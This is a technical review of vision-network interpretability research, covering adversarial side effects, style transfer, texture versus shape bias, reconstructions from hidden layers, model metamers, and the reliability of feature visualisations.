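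Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of small squares) on four sets of small photographs. In most of these tests, they inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores to force the class directions to overlap. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed the scores of classes other than the source and target, and tested whether the overlaps predicted these side effects. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10.

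Some of that 0.89 follows from geometry. In two dimensions, a change that moves from one class towards another can vary little in other ways, and its direction determines how all ten scores change. The narrow layer also lowered accuracy on clean images from 89% to 59%, although Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in the overlaps of a ResNet-50 that lost less accuracy. The result with 10 dimensions may be the most informative, because attacks still succeeded there but overlap between the class directions explained little about them.

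In one experiment without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can therefore create the same conditions as a narrow layer, though the highest correlations appeared only under heavy penalties. Real classifiers can also have fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers.

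Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they present their explanation as a complement to the others. Their main results concern the directions of known classes at the end of the network. Extending these results to hidden features in the middle layers requires a way to find those features. Gorton and Lewis instead changed the amount of superposition and observed the effect on robustness.

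It remains unclear how unusual attacked representations are. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit overlap to activate features in combinations that natural images do not produce. Consistent with this, Sabour and colleagues found that the representations produced by attacks on the label fitted poorly among their natural neighbours. But when they optimised images to match a guide image's representation, the results fitted well. A concept vector or dictionary learned from clean images may therefore receive activations unlike any in its training data, or ordinary activations that belong to a different picture. A check for unusual activations could miss the second kind of attack even if it caught the first.

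## What does stylisation remove from the hidden layers, and what survives?

Style transfer works through hidden activations, as gradient attacks do, but the activations usually come from VGG, an older convolutional classifier, rather than the network under study. Style transfer replaces some statistics of VGG's channels and keeps the rest. Finding out whether a ResNet or a vision transformer loses the same information requires measurements on those networks.

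### How style transfer works

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced the method. Let $F_{ik}$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$ in one layer of VGG. They describe the style of an image by the layer's Gram matrix,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}.$$

An entry of the Gram matrix is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are active in the same places. If one channel responds to orange and another to curved strokes, the matrix records how often orange and curved strokes occur together. Each entry sums over all positions, so rearranging the positions leaves the matrix unchanged. The matrix therefore captures texture but not where in the image it appears.

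To redraw a photograph in the style of a painting, Gatys and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,k}\big(F_{ik} - P_{ik}\big)^2 + \beta \sum_{l} \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\big)^2.$$

The first term compares the new image's activations with the photograph's activations $P$ in one fairly deep layer. The second compares the new image's Gram matrices with the painting's Gram matrices $A^l$ in five layers, from the shallowest to the deepest block of the network. $N_l$ and $M_l$ are the numbers of channels and positions in layer $l$, and the weights $w_l$ are equal.

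Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that this does not completely separate content from style, and that usually no image satisfies both terms perfectly. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If the style term dominates, hardly any of the photograph's content remains visible.

The search can take minutes per image. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced it with a single pass through a network. Their method, AdaIN, takes the activations of the photograph, $x$, and of the style image, $y$, in one layer of VGG-19. It computes each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions and gives the photograph's channels the values of the style image:

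$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

Suppose a channel that responds to brushstrokes has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the photograph, and a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the painting. A position with an activation of 0.4 is two standard deviations above the photograph's mean, so AdaIN moves it to 2.0, which is two standard deviations above the painting's mean. The channel becomes more active overall, but the positions where it was most active remain the most active. A trained decoder then turns the adjusted activations into a picture.

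A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix equals $M(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)$, so matching every channel's mean and standard deviation, as AdaIN does, also matches the diagonal. It does not constrain the other entries, which record how channels occur together. In a layer with 512 channels, AdaIN sets 1,024 numbers, whereas the Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Even so, Huang and Belongie found that training the decoder with a Gram matrix loss gave similar results.

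AdaIN changes only the overall level and spread of each channel in the layer where it operates. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each channel there has 28 × 28 = 784 values, and their spatial pattern stays the same. The stylised picture does not reproduce these adjusted activations exactly, because the decoder is imperfect and the formula can give negative values, which a ReLU layer cannot output. The spatial patterns are also not guaranteed to survive in other layers of VGG, let alone in another network.

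### Cue-conflict images and the claim of texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) popularised the idea that classifiers depend on texture. They used the slower, iterative style transfer to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. The textures came from 48 images, which were either close-ups of skin or fur or pictures of many identical objects side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image could not be due to a failure to recognise its sources.

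The study's nine experiments comprised 48,560 trials with 97 human observers. In each trial, an observer saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then had to click on one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted the answers that matched the shape, $N_{\text{shape}}$, and those that matched the texture, $N_{\text{texture}}$, and computed the shape bias

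$$B = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

VGG-16 is closely related to the network that supplied the style statistics, so its score might be low partly because the textures suit its features unusually well. However, the other networks were also biased towards texture.

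The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports how common such answers were for a ResNet-50 on the same kind of image. The network assigned 11.7% of the images to the shape category, 48.4% to the texture category and the remaining 39.9% to some other category. Its shape bias of 19.5% is calculated from the first two figures alone.

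Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether training could change the preference. They made Stylized-ImageNet by using AdaIN to redraw every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Because the paintings are unrelated to the class labels, a network can't learn the classes from the new textures. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

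| Network and training data | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9, Stylized-ImageNet | 10.9% | 10.0% |

BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50 whose units each take input from a window of at most 9 × 9 pixels. It can classify many ordinary photographs from these windows, but not stylised ones, even after training on stylised images. Stylisation therefore removes most of the evidence about the class that such small windows contain. An ordinary ResNet-50 can combine evidence across the whole picture, and after training on stylised images its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose to 81%.

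The standard ResNet-50's fall from 92.9% to 16.4% could mean that stylisation destroys the information about the object, or that the information survives in a form the last layer can't use, since that layer learned its weights from the activations of clean photographs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the hidden layers.

### Shape that the output does not use

Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ordinary ImageNet training and fitted linear probes to their activations on cue-conflict images. One probe predicted the shape category and another the texture category. With 16 categories, random guessing would be 6.25% accurate. The last two columns show how often the networks' own predictions matched the shape category and the texture category.

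| Network and layer | Shape, probe | Texture, probe | Shape, network's answer | Texture, network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

Probes could decode shape more easily than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, although the network's own classifications favoured texture. ResNet-50 also retained far more shape information than it used in its classifications. Part of this gap arises because the probes were trained on stylised images and the networks' output layers were not. But the probes could not have decoded shape if the frozen layers had discarded it.

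Shape became harder to decode towards the output, through AlexNet's fully connected layers and after the pooling step in ResNet-50. The drop in ResNet-50 is simple to explain, because pooling averages each channel over its 7 × 7 positions and so discards where in the image the channel was active. The channel mean is also one of the two statistics that AdaIN changes, though AdaIN changes it in VGG. Pooling also leaves a linear probe with 49 times fewer values, so some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising even if pooling had no special effect on shape.

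Hermann and colleagues trace the preference for texture mainly to the training data. Standard training uses random crops that may contain as little as 8% of a photograph, and such a crop often shows an animal's fur but not its outline. When they used larger crops, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2% without any stylised training images. The model chose the correct shape for 38.3% of cue-conflict images instead of 11.7%, though its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

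Architecture mattered much less in their tests. A ResNet-50 that used attention instead of convolutions had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Networks trained on large letters made of small ones learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

### How much of each layer follows shape?

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a representation, but not how strongly that property shapes the representation as a whole. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated that strength from pairs of stylised images. They used AdaIN to redraw single-object photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with pixel-level object masks, each in the same five textures. Two versions of one photograph in different textures form a same-shape pair, and photographs of two different categories in the same texture form a same-texture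 pair.

For each unit $i$ they compute the correlation between its activations on the two members, $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$, across many pairs of one kind:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}.$$

A high correlation on same-shape pairs means that the unit's activation depends on the original photograph more than on its new texture. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write out how the correlations become a share of the layer. They average them over all units to get $\rho_{\text{shape}}$ and $\rho_{\text{texture}}$, add a "residual" factor whose correlation they fix at 1, and compute

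$$\text{share}_k = \frac{e^{\rho_k}}{e^{\rho_{\text{shape}}} + e^{\rho_{\text{texture}}} + e}.$$

Islam and colleagues report these shares as percentages of neurons for the five stages of ResNet-50:

| Stage | Shape, ImageNet training | Texture, ImageNet training | Shape, Stylized-ImageNet training | Texture, Stylized-ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
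| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

They conclude that every stage encodes shape, and that training on stylised images mainly changes the last two stages. The second conclusion follows from the table, but the first doesn't. The formula never gives a share of zero, so each stage's share has to be compared with what the formula gives for a layer that ignores shape completely.

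In a layer whose units follow texture alone, the correlation on same-texture pairs would be 1. On same-shape pairs it would be −0.25, because the two versions always have different textures from a set of five. If a unit responds strongly to the first texture, its responses to the other four must average below its overall mean. From these values, the formula gives a shape share of 12.5% and a texture share of 43.7%. That texture share is 27.99 of the first stage's 64 channels, which rounds down to 27, or 42.2%. The figures reported for stage 1 therefore match those of a texture-only layer exactly.

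Inverting the formula gives the fraction of a unit's variance that depends only on the photograph, averaged over the layer's units, as $(\rho_{\text{shape}} + 0.25)/1.25$. For stage 4, this fraction is about 11% after ordinary training and 21% after training on stylised images. For stage 5, it is about 15% and 47%. The training data therefore affects the last stage much more than the reported rise from 17.0% to 26.2% suggests.

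The early stages may contain shape information despite their low values. Islam and colleagues work with one value per channel, which suggests that they averaged each channel over all positions, removing the layout before measuring. In another experiment they kept the positions and trained a small read-out network to separate objects from the background in clean photographs. The overlap between its masks and the true ones rose from 44.7% at stage 1 to 59.6% at stage 3 and 70.6% at stage 5. Combining all the stages gave 77.3%, so the early stages hold some information about outlines that the last stage has lost.

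"Shape" also has a broad meaning in the estimate from pairs. Two versions of one photograph share everything AdaIN preserves, including the background and the object's position, so a unit that responds to a horizon would count towards shape.

Oliveira and colleagues applied the estimate to the penultimate layers of 624 ImageNet models, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They divided the shape share by the sum of the shape and texture shares and compared the result with the models' shape bias on cue-conflict images. The correlation was 0.66, so each measure accounts for about 44% of the variance in the other. This supports the estimate, particularly since the two measures used different stylised images. But in many models, the balance between shape and texture in the hidden layers could still differ from the balance in the answers.

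They also found a correlation of −0.91 between the shape and texture shares, which they interpreted as competition between the two kinds of feature. Some of this correlation follows from the method, because both shares are parts of the same variance. When more of a unit's variance depends on the photograph, less can depend on the texture.

### The case against texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The supposed textures also contain colours, contours and parts of silhouettes, so a network that chooses the "chair" texture may be recognising pieces of a chair. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. The human observers answered by clicking icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged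 them to attend to shape.

Their other objection is that when shape and texture conflict, a network may classify an image by its texture because the texture is more conspicuous there, even if the network depends mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one kind of information at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces to disrupt global shape, and use a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale.

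Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same images from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. ViT, DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
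| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

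Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. This holds for 88% of ImageNet classes, which lose more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. The exceptions include zebra, corn and stone wall, which depend unusually little on local shape, as one would expect of objects with distinctive repeating patterns. Networks trained on satellite images, however, depended strongly on texture.

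The 27.6% and 79.5% figures are not fully comparable, because the two changes are not equally severe. By the paper's own measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, whereas smoothing left about 52% of the texture. The paper acknowledges that suppression is incomplete and can introduce artefacts such as the edges of the shuffled blocks. A stronger filter might have produced a larger drop for texture, but it would also have damaged more of the shape.

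The two studies disagree partly because they define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, such as a picture filled with bottles, while Burgert and colleagues count such small contours as local shape. Shuffling a 224-pixel image in a 6 × 6 grid cuts it into pieces about 37 pixels wide, which breaks many patterns that Geirhos and colleagues would have called texture. In both studies, the standard ResNet-50 depends more on small structures than on the overall outline. It kept 83.2% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, which disrupts the outline.

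The same table weakens the idea that this preference is built into convolutional networks. Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, and the plain ViT did little better than the retrained ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues note that some pretrained models may have benefited from training on images altered in ways that resemble the test, such as by deleting blocks. This would make them robust to the shuffling without making their use of shape more human-like.

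Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise the cues by asking 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape in the original test partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

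Kim, Lee and colleagues also show that measured shape bias depends on which classes the networks can choose from. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting them to preselected classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Applied to these averages, the shape-bias formula gives 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, although the networks and images are the same. Because the formula is a ratio, it also gives the same value for a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

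They propose separate test images for shape and texture, and score each cue by how highly the network ranks the correct class. This avoids the ratio, but the two sets of images come from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so a difference between the scores could also come from the choice of objects.

Despite these criticisms, researchers still use the original ratio. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median shape bias across categories, so its figures are not directly comparable with averages from other studies. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that training vision encoders with language guidance shifts their answers on cue-conflict images towards shape. CLIP's results in the suppression test are consistent with this, although CLIP differs from the other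 models in its training data as well as its use of captions.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that vision-language models do not simply inherit the shape or texture bias of their vision encoder, and that the text prompt can shift their answers towards either. An encoder that does not receive the text produces the same representation of an image whatever the prompt, so the shift must arise after the encoder. The model's answers are therefore a poor guide to what the encoder represents.

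### Reading stylised images with tools fitted on clean ones

Hermann and colleagues fitted their probes to stylised images, but most explanation tools are fitted to clean ones. Islam and colleagues trained read-out networks to mark objects in clean photographs, then tested them on stylised ones. One read-out had to separate objects from the background, and another also had to assign each pixel to the right category.

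For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the read-out's overlap with the true object masks was 70.6% to 79.8% on clean photographs, depending on the read-out's size, and 45.7% on stylised ones. When the read-out also had to name the category, the overlap was 50.9% to 61.6% on clean photographs and 8.5% on stylised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better on stylised photographs, with an overlap of 60.3% for the masks alone and 26.4% when the category was also required.

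Hermann and colleagues' probes identified the shape category of 66.2% of stylised images from the representations of a similar network, so the failure of the read-out fitted on clean photographs does not prove that the information is gone. The tasks differ, since marking every pixel is harder than naming one object. Still, both results are consistent with stylisation moving shape information to directions that that read-out does not cover.

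A unit labelled "wheel" may stop responding to a stylised car even though people can still see the wheels. A new probe trained on stylised images can then test whether the layer still contains information about them. If the probe detects the wheels, the unit's label is no longer a reliable guide to what the layer contains. If it doesn't, the layer has probably lost that information, though a linear probe could also miss information stored in a more complicated form.

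Such a test also needs a control for the style-transfer network, whose decoder blurs details and leaves artefacts. Using the photograph as its own style image provides this control. Since $\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, x) = x$, the decoder produces a copy with the original style but the same kinds of artefact. Comparing the stylised image with this copy, instead of with the photograph, separates the effect of the new style from that of the decoder. The pairs that Islam and colleagues used do not allow this comparison, because both images are stylised. Their correlations describe how the representation varies among stylised images and do not measure how far it has moved from that of the clean photograph.

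Even with the control, a stylised image tests only the properties that style transfer changes. If a layer represents two versions of a photograph nearly identically, it is invariant to the difference between those two styles, but not necessarily to texture in general. A network's choice between conflicting cues also does not show how much it uses each one on a clean photograph, where shape and texture agree. Finding that out requires changing the cues separately, as Burgert and colleagues did, or intervening on the hidden activations and measuring the effect on the output.

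## What do images reconstructed from hidden layers show?

Unlike linear probing, reconstructing an image from a hidden representation does not require the researcher to choose in advance which property to test for. Researchers have tried this for over a decade. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), early reconstructions from shallow layers preserved photographic detail, while those from deeper layers increasingly showed only the content to which the layer had not become invariant.

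A decoder that returns a single picture has to fill in the details that the layer discarded. Rombach and colleagues sampled these details instead, and applied the method to attacked images and stylised images.

### Separating what a layer keeps from what it discards

The method starts with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a code $\bar z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from it. For animal images, the code has 128 numbers, and the autoencoder was trained on images of carnivorous mammals from ImageNet and a second collection of animal photographs. Because the code must hold enough information to rebuild the image, it includes properties that the classifier's layer leaves out.

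A second network, $t$, takes the code and removes whatever the representation $h = h(x)$ already determines. (Rombach and colleagues write $z$ for this representation.) The remainder,

$$v = t(\bar z \mid h),$$

stands for the layer's invariances. The network $t$ is invertible for any given $h$, so $h$ and $v$ together give back the code exactly. It consists of twenty blocks, each of which scales and shifts one half of the vector by amounts computed from the other half and from $h$, and then does the same with the halves swapped. Subtracting the shifts and dividing by the scales undoes each step.

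Training pushes $v$ towards a standard normal distribution regardless of $h$. If it succeeds, $v$ contains no information about $h$, and one can sample images that share a representation by drawing $v$ at random:

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar z = t^{-1}(v \mid h), \qquad \bar x = D(\bar z).$$

The probability of a code then follows from the rule for changing variables,

$$p(\bar z \mid h) = \mathcal{N}\big(t(\bar z \mid h)\big)\,\big|\det \nabla t(\bar z \mid h)\big|,$$

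where the determinant measures how much $t$ stretches the space of codes around $\bar z$. Maximising this probability over the training images means minimising

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|t(\bar z \mid h)\big\|^2 - \log \big|\det \nabla t(\bar z \mid h)\big| + \text{constant}.$$

The first term pulls every $v$ towards zero. On its own, it would let $t$ shrink all codes to almost zero, and the second term penalises that shrinking.

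Rombach and colleagues sampled 250 reconstructions for each of 100 faces to see what each layer of FaceNet, a face recognition network, keeps. Variation among the reconstructions grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the pose in particular began to change. But glasses stayed visible at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity.

They also tested the method on a case where the right answer was fairly clear. They trained SqueezeNet to identify handwritten digits in random colours, so colour was useless for the task. They then used another network, which splits the code into digit, digit colour and background colour, to measure how much of each factor's variance a late layer explained. Between 4,000 and 36,000 training steps, the figure fell from 38.4% to 2.8% for background colour and rose from 2.6% to 36.1% for the digit. This is good evidence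 that the method works, at least on images like those it was fitted to.

### A Siamese cat becomes a mountain lion

For the attack experiment, Rombach and colleagues used FGSM on a ResNet-101. In their main example, the network correctly classifies a photograph as "Siamese cat" but classifies the attacked copy $x^*$, which looks the same, as "mountain lion". They compute $v$ from the clean photograph, replace the clean representation with the attacked one, $h^* = h(x^*)$, and decode

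$$\bar x^* = D\big(t^{-1}(v \mid h^*)\big).$$

(The paper prints $t$ here, but the formula should use its inverse.) With the clean $h$ in place of $h^*$, the formula would return $D(E(x))$, the autoencoder's ordinary copy of the photograph. Any visible difference from that copy therefore comes from the change in the representation.

The images decoded from successive layers gradually look less like the Siamese cat and more like the mountain lion. FGSM, as described in the paper, is untargeted, so mountain lion is the class the attack happened to produce. The four other examples also involve closely related animals: African wild dog and dhole, snow leopard and leopard, two terriers, and two spaniels. Small changes to the coat and face are enough to turn one animal into the other, so the examples don't show what the reconstructions would look like if an attack changed the prediction to an unrelated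 class, such as from truck to banana.

Rombach and colleagues compare the drift with the amount of invariance in each layer. They measure this as the share of the code's variance that remains when the representation is fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{v}\; t^{-1}(v \mid h(x'))}{\mathrm{Var}_{x,\,v}\; t^{-1}(v \mid h(x))}\right].$$

A value of 0 means the representation determines the code completely, and a value of 1 means it gives no information about the code. Layers with higher values drifted further, and the paper concludes that increasing invariance causes vulnerability to attacks. But invariance and the attack's effect both grow with depth, and the effect may grow for other reasons, such as small changes compounding from layer to layer. These causes can't be separated using a few layers of one network, so a better test would be to compare networks that differ in invariance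 at the same depth.

The picture of the mountain lion is only a guess at what an ordinary photograph with a representation like $h^*$ would show, and such a photograph may not exist. The decoded image shows a mountain lion because the method searches for images that are likely under its training data, and $t$ learned from ordinary photographs which codes go with which representations. But $h^*$ doesn't rule out a Siamese cat, since the attacked photograph has exactly this representation and looks like one.

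Nothing in the method would reveal this, because the inverse $t^{-1}$ accepts any $h^*$ and returns 128 numbers, which a decoder trained on animals turns into an animal. The paper's comparison on AlexNet shows how little the quality of the picture depends on the layer. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images look more natural. Images sampled from the fifth convolutional layer had an FID of 23.6, and those sampled from the class probabilities alone had 27.4. For an older decoder, which returns one picture per representation, the FID rose from 25.2 to 352.6 between the same two layers. Rombach and colleagues count the absence of artefacts as an advantage, which it is for clean images, but artefacts might have been a useful warning when an image had been attacked.

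Rombach and colleagues do not report two simple checks that would be more informative than the decoded picture. The first is to feed the decoded mountain lion back into the ResNet-101 and see whether its representation is close to $h^*$. The second is to compare $h^*$ directly with the representations of real mountain lions, which needs no decoder. Sabour and colleagues made the second kind of comparison on another network and found that the representations produced by attacks on the label fitted poorly among the neighbouring representations of natural images. If the same holds for the ResNet-101, the decoded picture resembles a mountain lion much more closely than $h^*$ resembles the representations of real mountain lions.

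Reconstructions from early layers also need careful interpretation, because a picture can stay the same when the representation has changed. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructs images from VGG19 features that were deliberately altered, with the size of the change measured by correlation distance (one minus the correlation with the original features). In early and middle layers, the pictures remained faithful even after substantial changes. The paper used a different reconstruction method, but its result means that an intact Siamese cat at a shallow layer doesn't show that the attack left that layer unchanged.

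### Objects from texture patches

In the stylisation experiment, Rombach and colleagues visualised the penultimate layers of two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet. They used BigGAN, a network that generates images of ImageNet classes, instead of their own decoder, and fitted $t$ to BigGAN images rather than photographs.

Images reconstructed from the representations of ordinary photographs showed the right object recognisably, both for the standard network and for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. When the input was a stylised image, the standard network's reconstructions lost the object, while those from the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet kept it. When the input was only a patch of texture, the standard network's reconstructions showed whole objects of the matching class, while the other network's did not. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet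 also produced representations of sketches that could be reconstructed as realistic pictures of the objects.

This fits the evidence for texture bias from cue-conflict images but may not add much to it. BigGAN takes a class as one of its inputs, so 128 of the 268 numbers in the code describe the class. The layer under study is also only one linear step from the class scores. The samples could therefore be little more than illustrations of the predicted class. BigGAN was also trained to generate objects, so it will tend to produce a whole animal even if the representation contains only fur. The outline in a sample is therefore not evidence that the network inferred a shape from the texture.

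The lost objects are just as hard to interpret. The penultimate layer comes after pooling, and Hermann and colleagues found shape harder to decode there with probes than in the layer before. Also, $t$ was fitted without stylised images, so it may have missed information that was still there. Because the code of every BigGAN image is known, one could test this by stylising generated images, keeping their codes, and fitting a new $t$ to the standard network's representations of the stylised versions. If the objects reappeared in the samples, the information would have survived in a form that the first $t$ could not decode.

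### Images that match the activations but look like noise

Images can also be reconstructed without favouring natural-looking ones. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the activations in one layer matched those of a natural image. They called these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and if, on three measures, its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of training images matched each other.

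People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision models in the first two experiments, people's accuracy fell with depth and came close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. The models, however, recognised the metamers as well as natural images. Networks trained without class labels gave similar results, and training on Stylized-ImageNet made no detectable difference in a test with 21 participants. A network can therefore lose much of its texture bias and still treat an image that looks like noise as equivalent to a photograph.

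Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the invariance is specific to each model. Recognising objects requires some invariances, such as to pose, but if a model had only those, other networks trained for the same task should have recognised its metamers. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, though still harder than natural images.

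The metamers are unrecognisable despite passing a strict test of whether their activations match, whereas Rombach and colleagues' decoded mountain lion looks entirely natural, but nobody has reported whether its activations match. How a reconstruction looks depends heavily on which images the method allows. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty that favours smooth images, the metamers of a standard AlexNet became easier to recognise, though the network was the same. They avoid such penalties in their main experiments because the penalties hide how far the network's invariances differ from human ones.

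Their method is biased towards noisy images, since the search begins with noise and may stop at the first match it finds. They acknowledge that it doesn't sample evenly from all matching images. The experiment shows that unrecognisable images with the right activations exist and are easy to find, but not what share of the matching images they make up. Their existence alone matters for explanations read from a late layer, which would be nearly the same for the metamer and the photograph, as they would for Sabour and colleagues' altered car and its guide image.

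### Does the network process synthetic images like natural ones?

Feature visualisation, which is closely related to reconstruction, starts from noise and searches for an image that strongly activates one unit. Researchers use the result as a picture of what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that this picture can be unrelated to how the unit behaves on photographs.

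They first built networks whose feature visualisations deliberately misrepresent what the units respond to in photographs. For example, a new unit can be connected to a unit that responds to feathers, a unit that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier that tells photographs from feature visualisations. The new unit copies the feather unit when the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut unit when it detects a visualisation. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Using this circuit on every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, another ImageNet classifier, let them rearrange all the visualisations at will, and the network's accuracy only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

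Normal networks contain no such circuit, so they also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They generated a visualisation for each class and measured, with rank correlations, how closely its activations in each layer resembled those of photographs of that class. The result is on a scale set by two comparisons between photographs:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{photos, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}.$$

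If $s = 1$, the visualisation of "cat" resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and if $s = 0$, it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does. $s$ was roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

This isn't very informative in the earliest layers, because two photographs of cats presumably have little more in common there than a cat and a pizza do. The denominator is then small, so even a good visualisation could score badly. The middle layers are more of a problem, since researchers often describe units there as detectors of object parts. If a visualisation activates the right class at the end without activating the usual part detectors, the network is processing it differently from a photograph.

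An adversarial image may do the same, and the test would work without changes. It would compare the attacked photograph of a Siamese cat with photographs of mountain lions, layer by layer and on the same scale, then repeat the comparison with the decoded picture of a mountain lion. If the decoded picture scored high and the attacked photograph scored low, the resemblance to a mountain lion would have come from the decoder.

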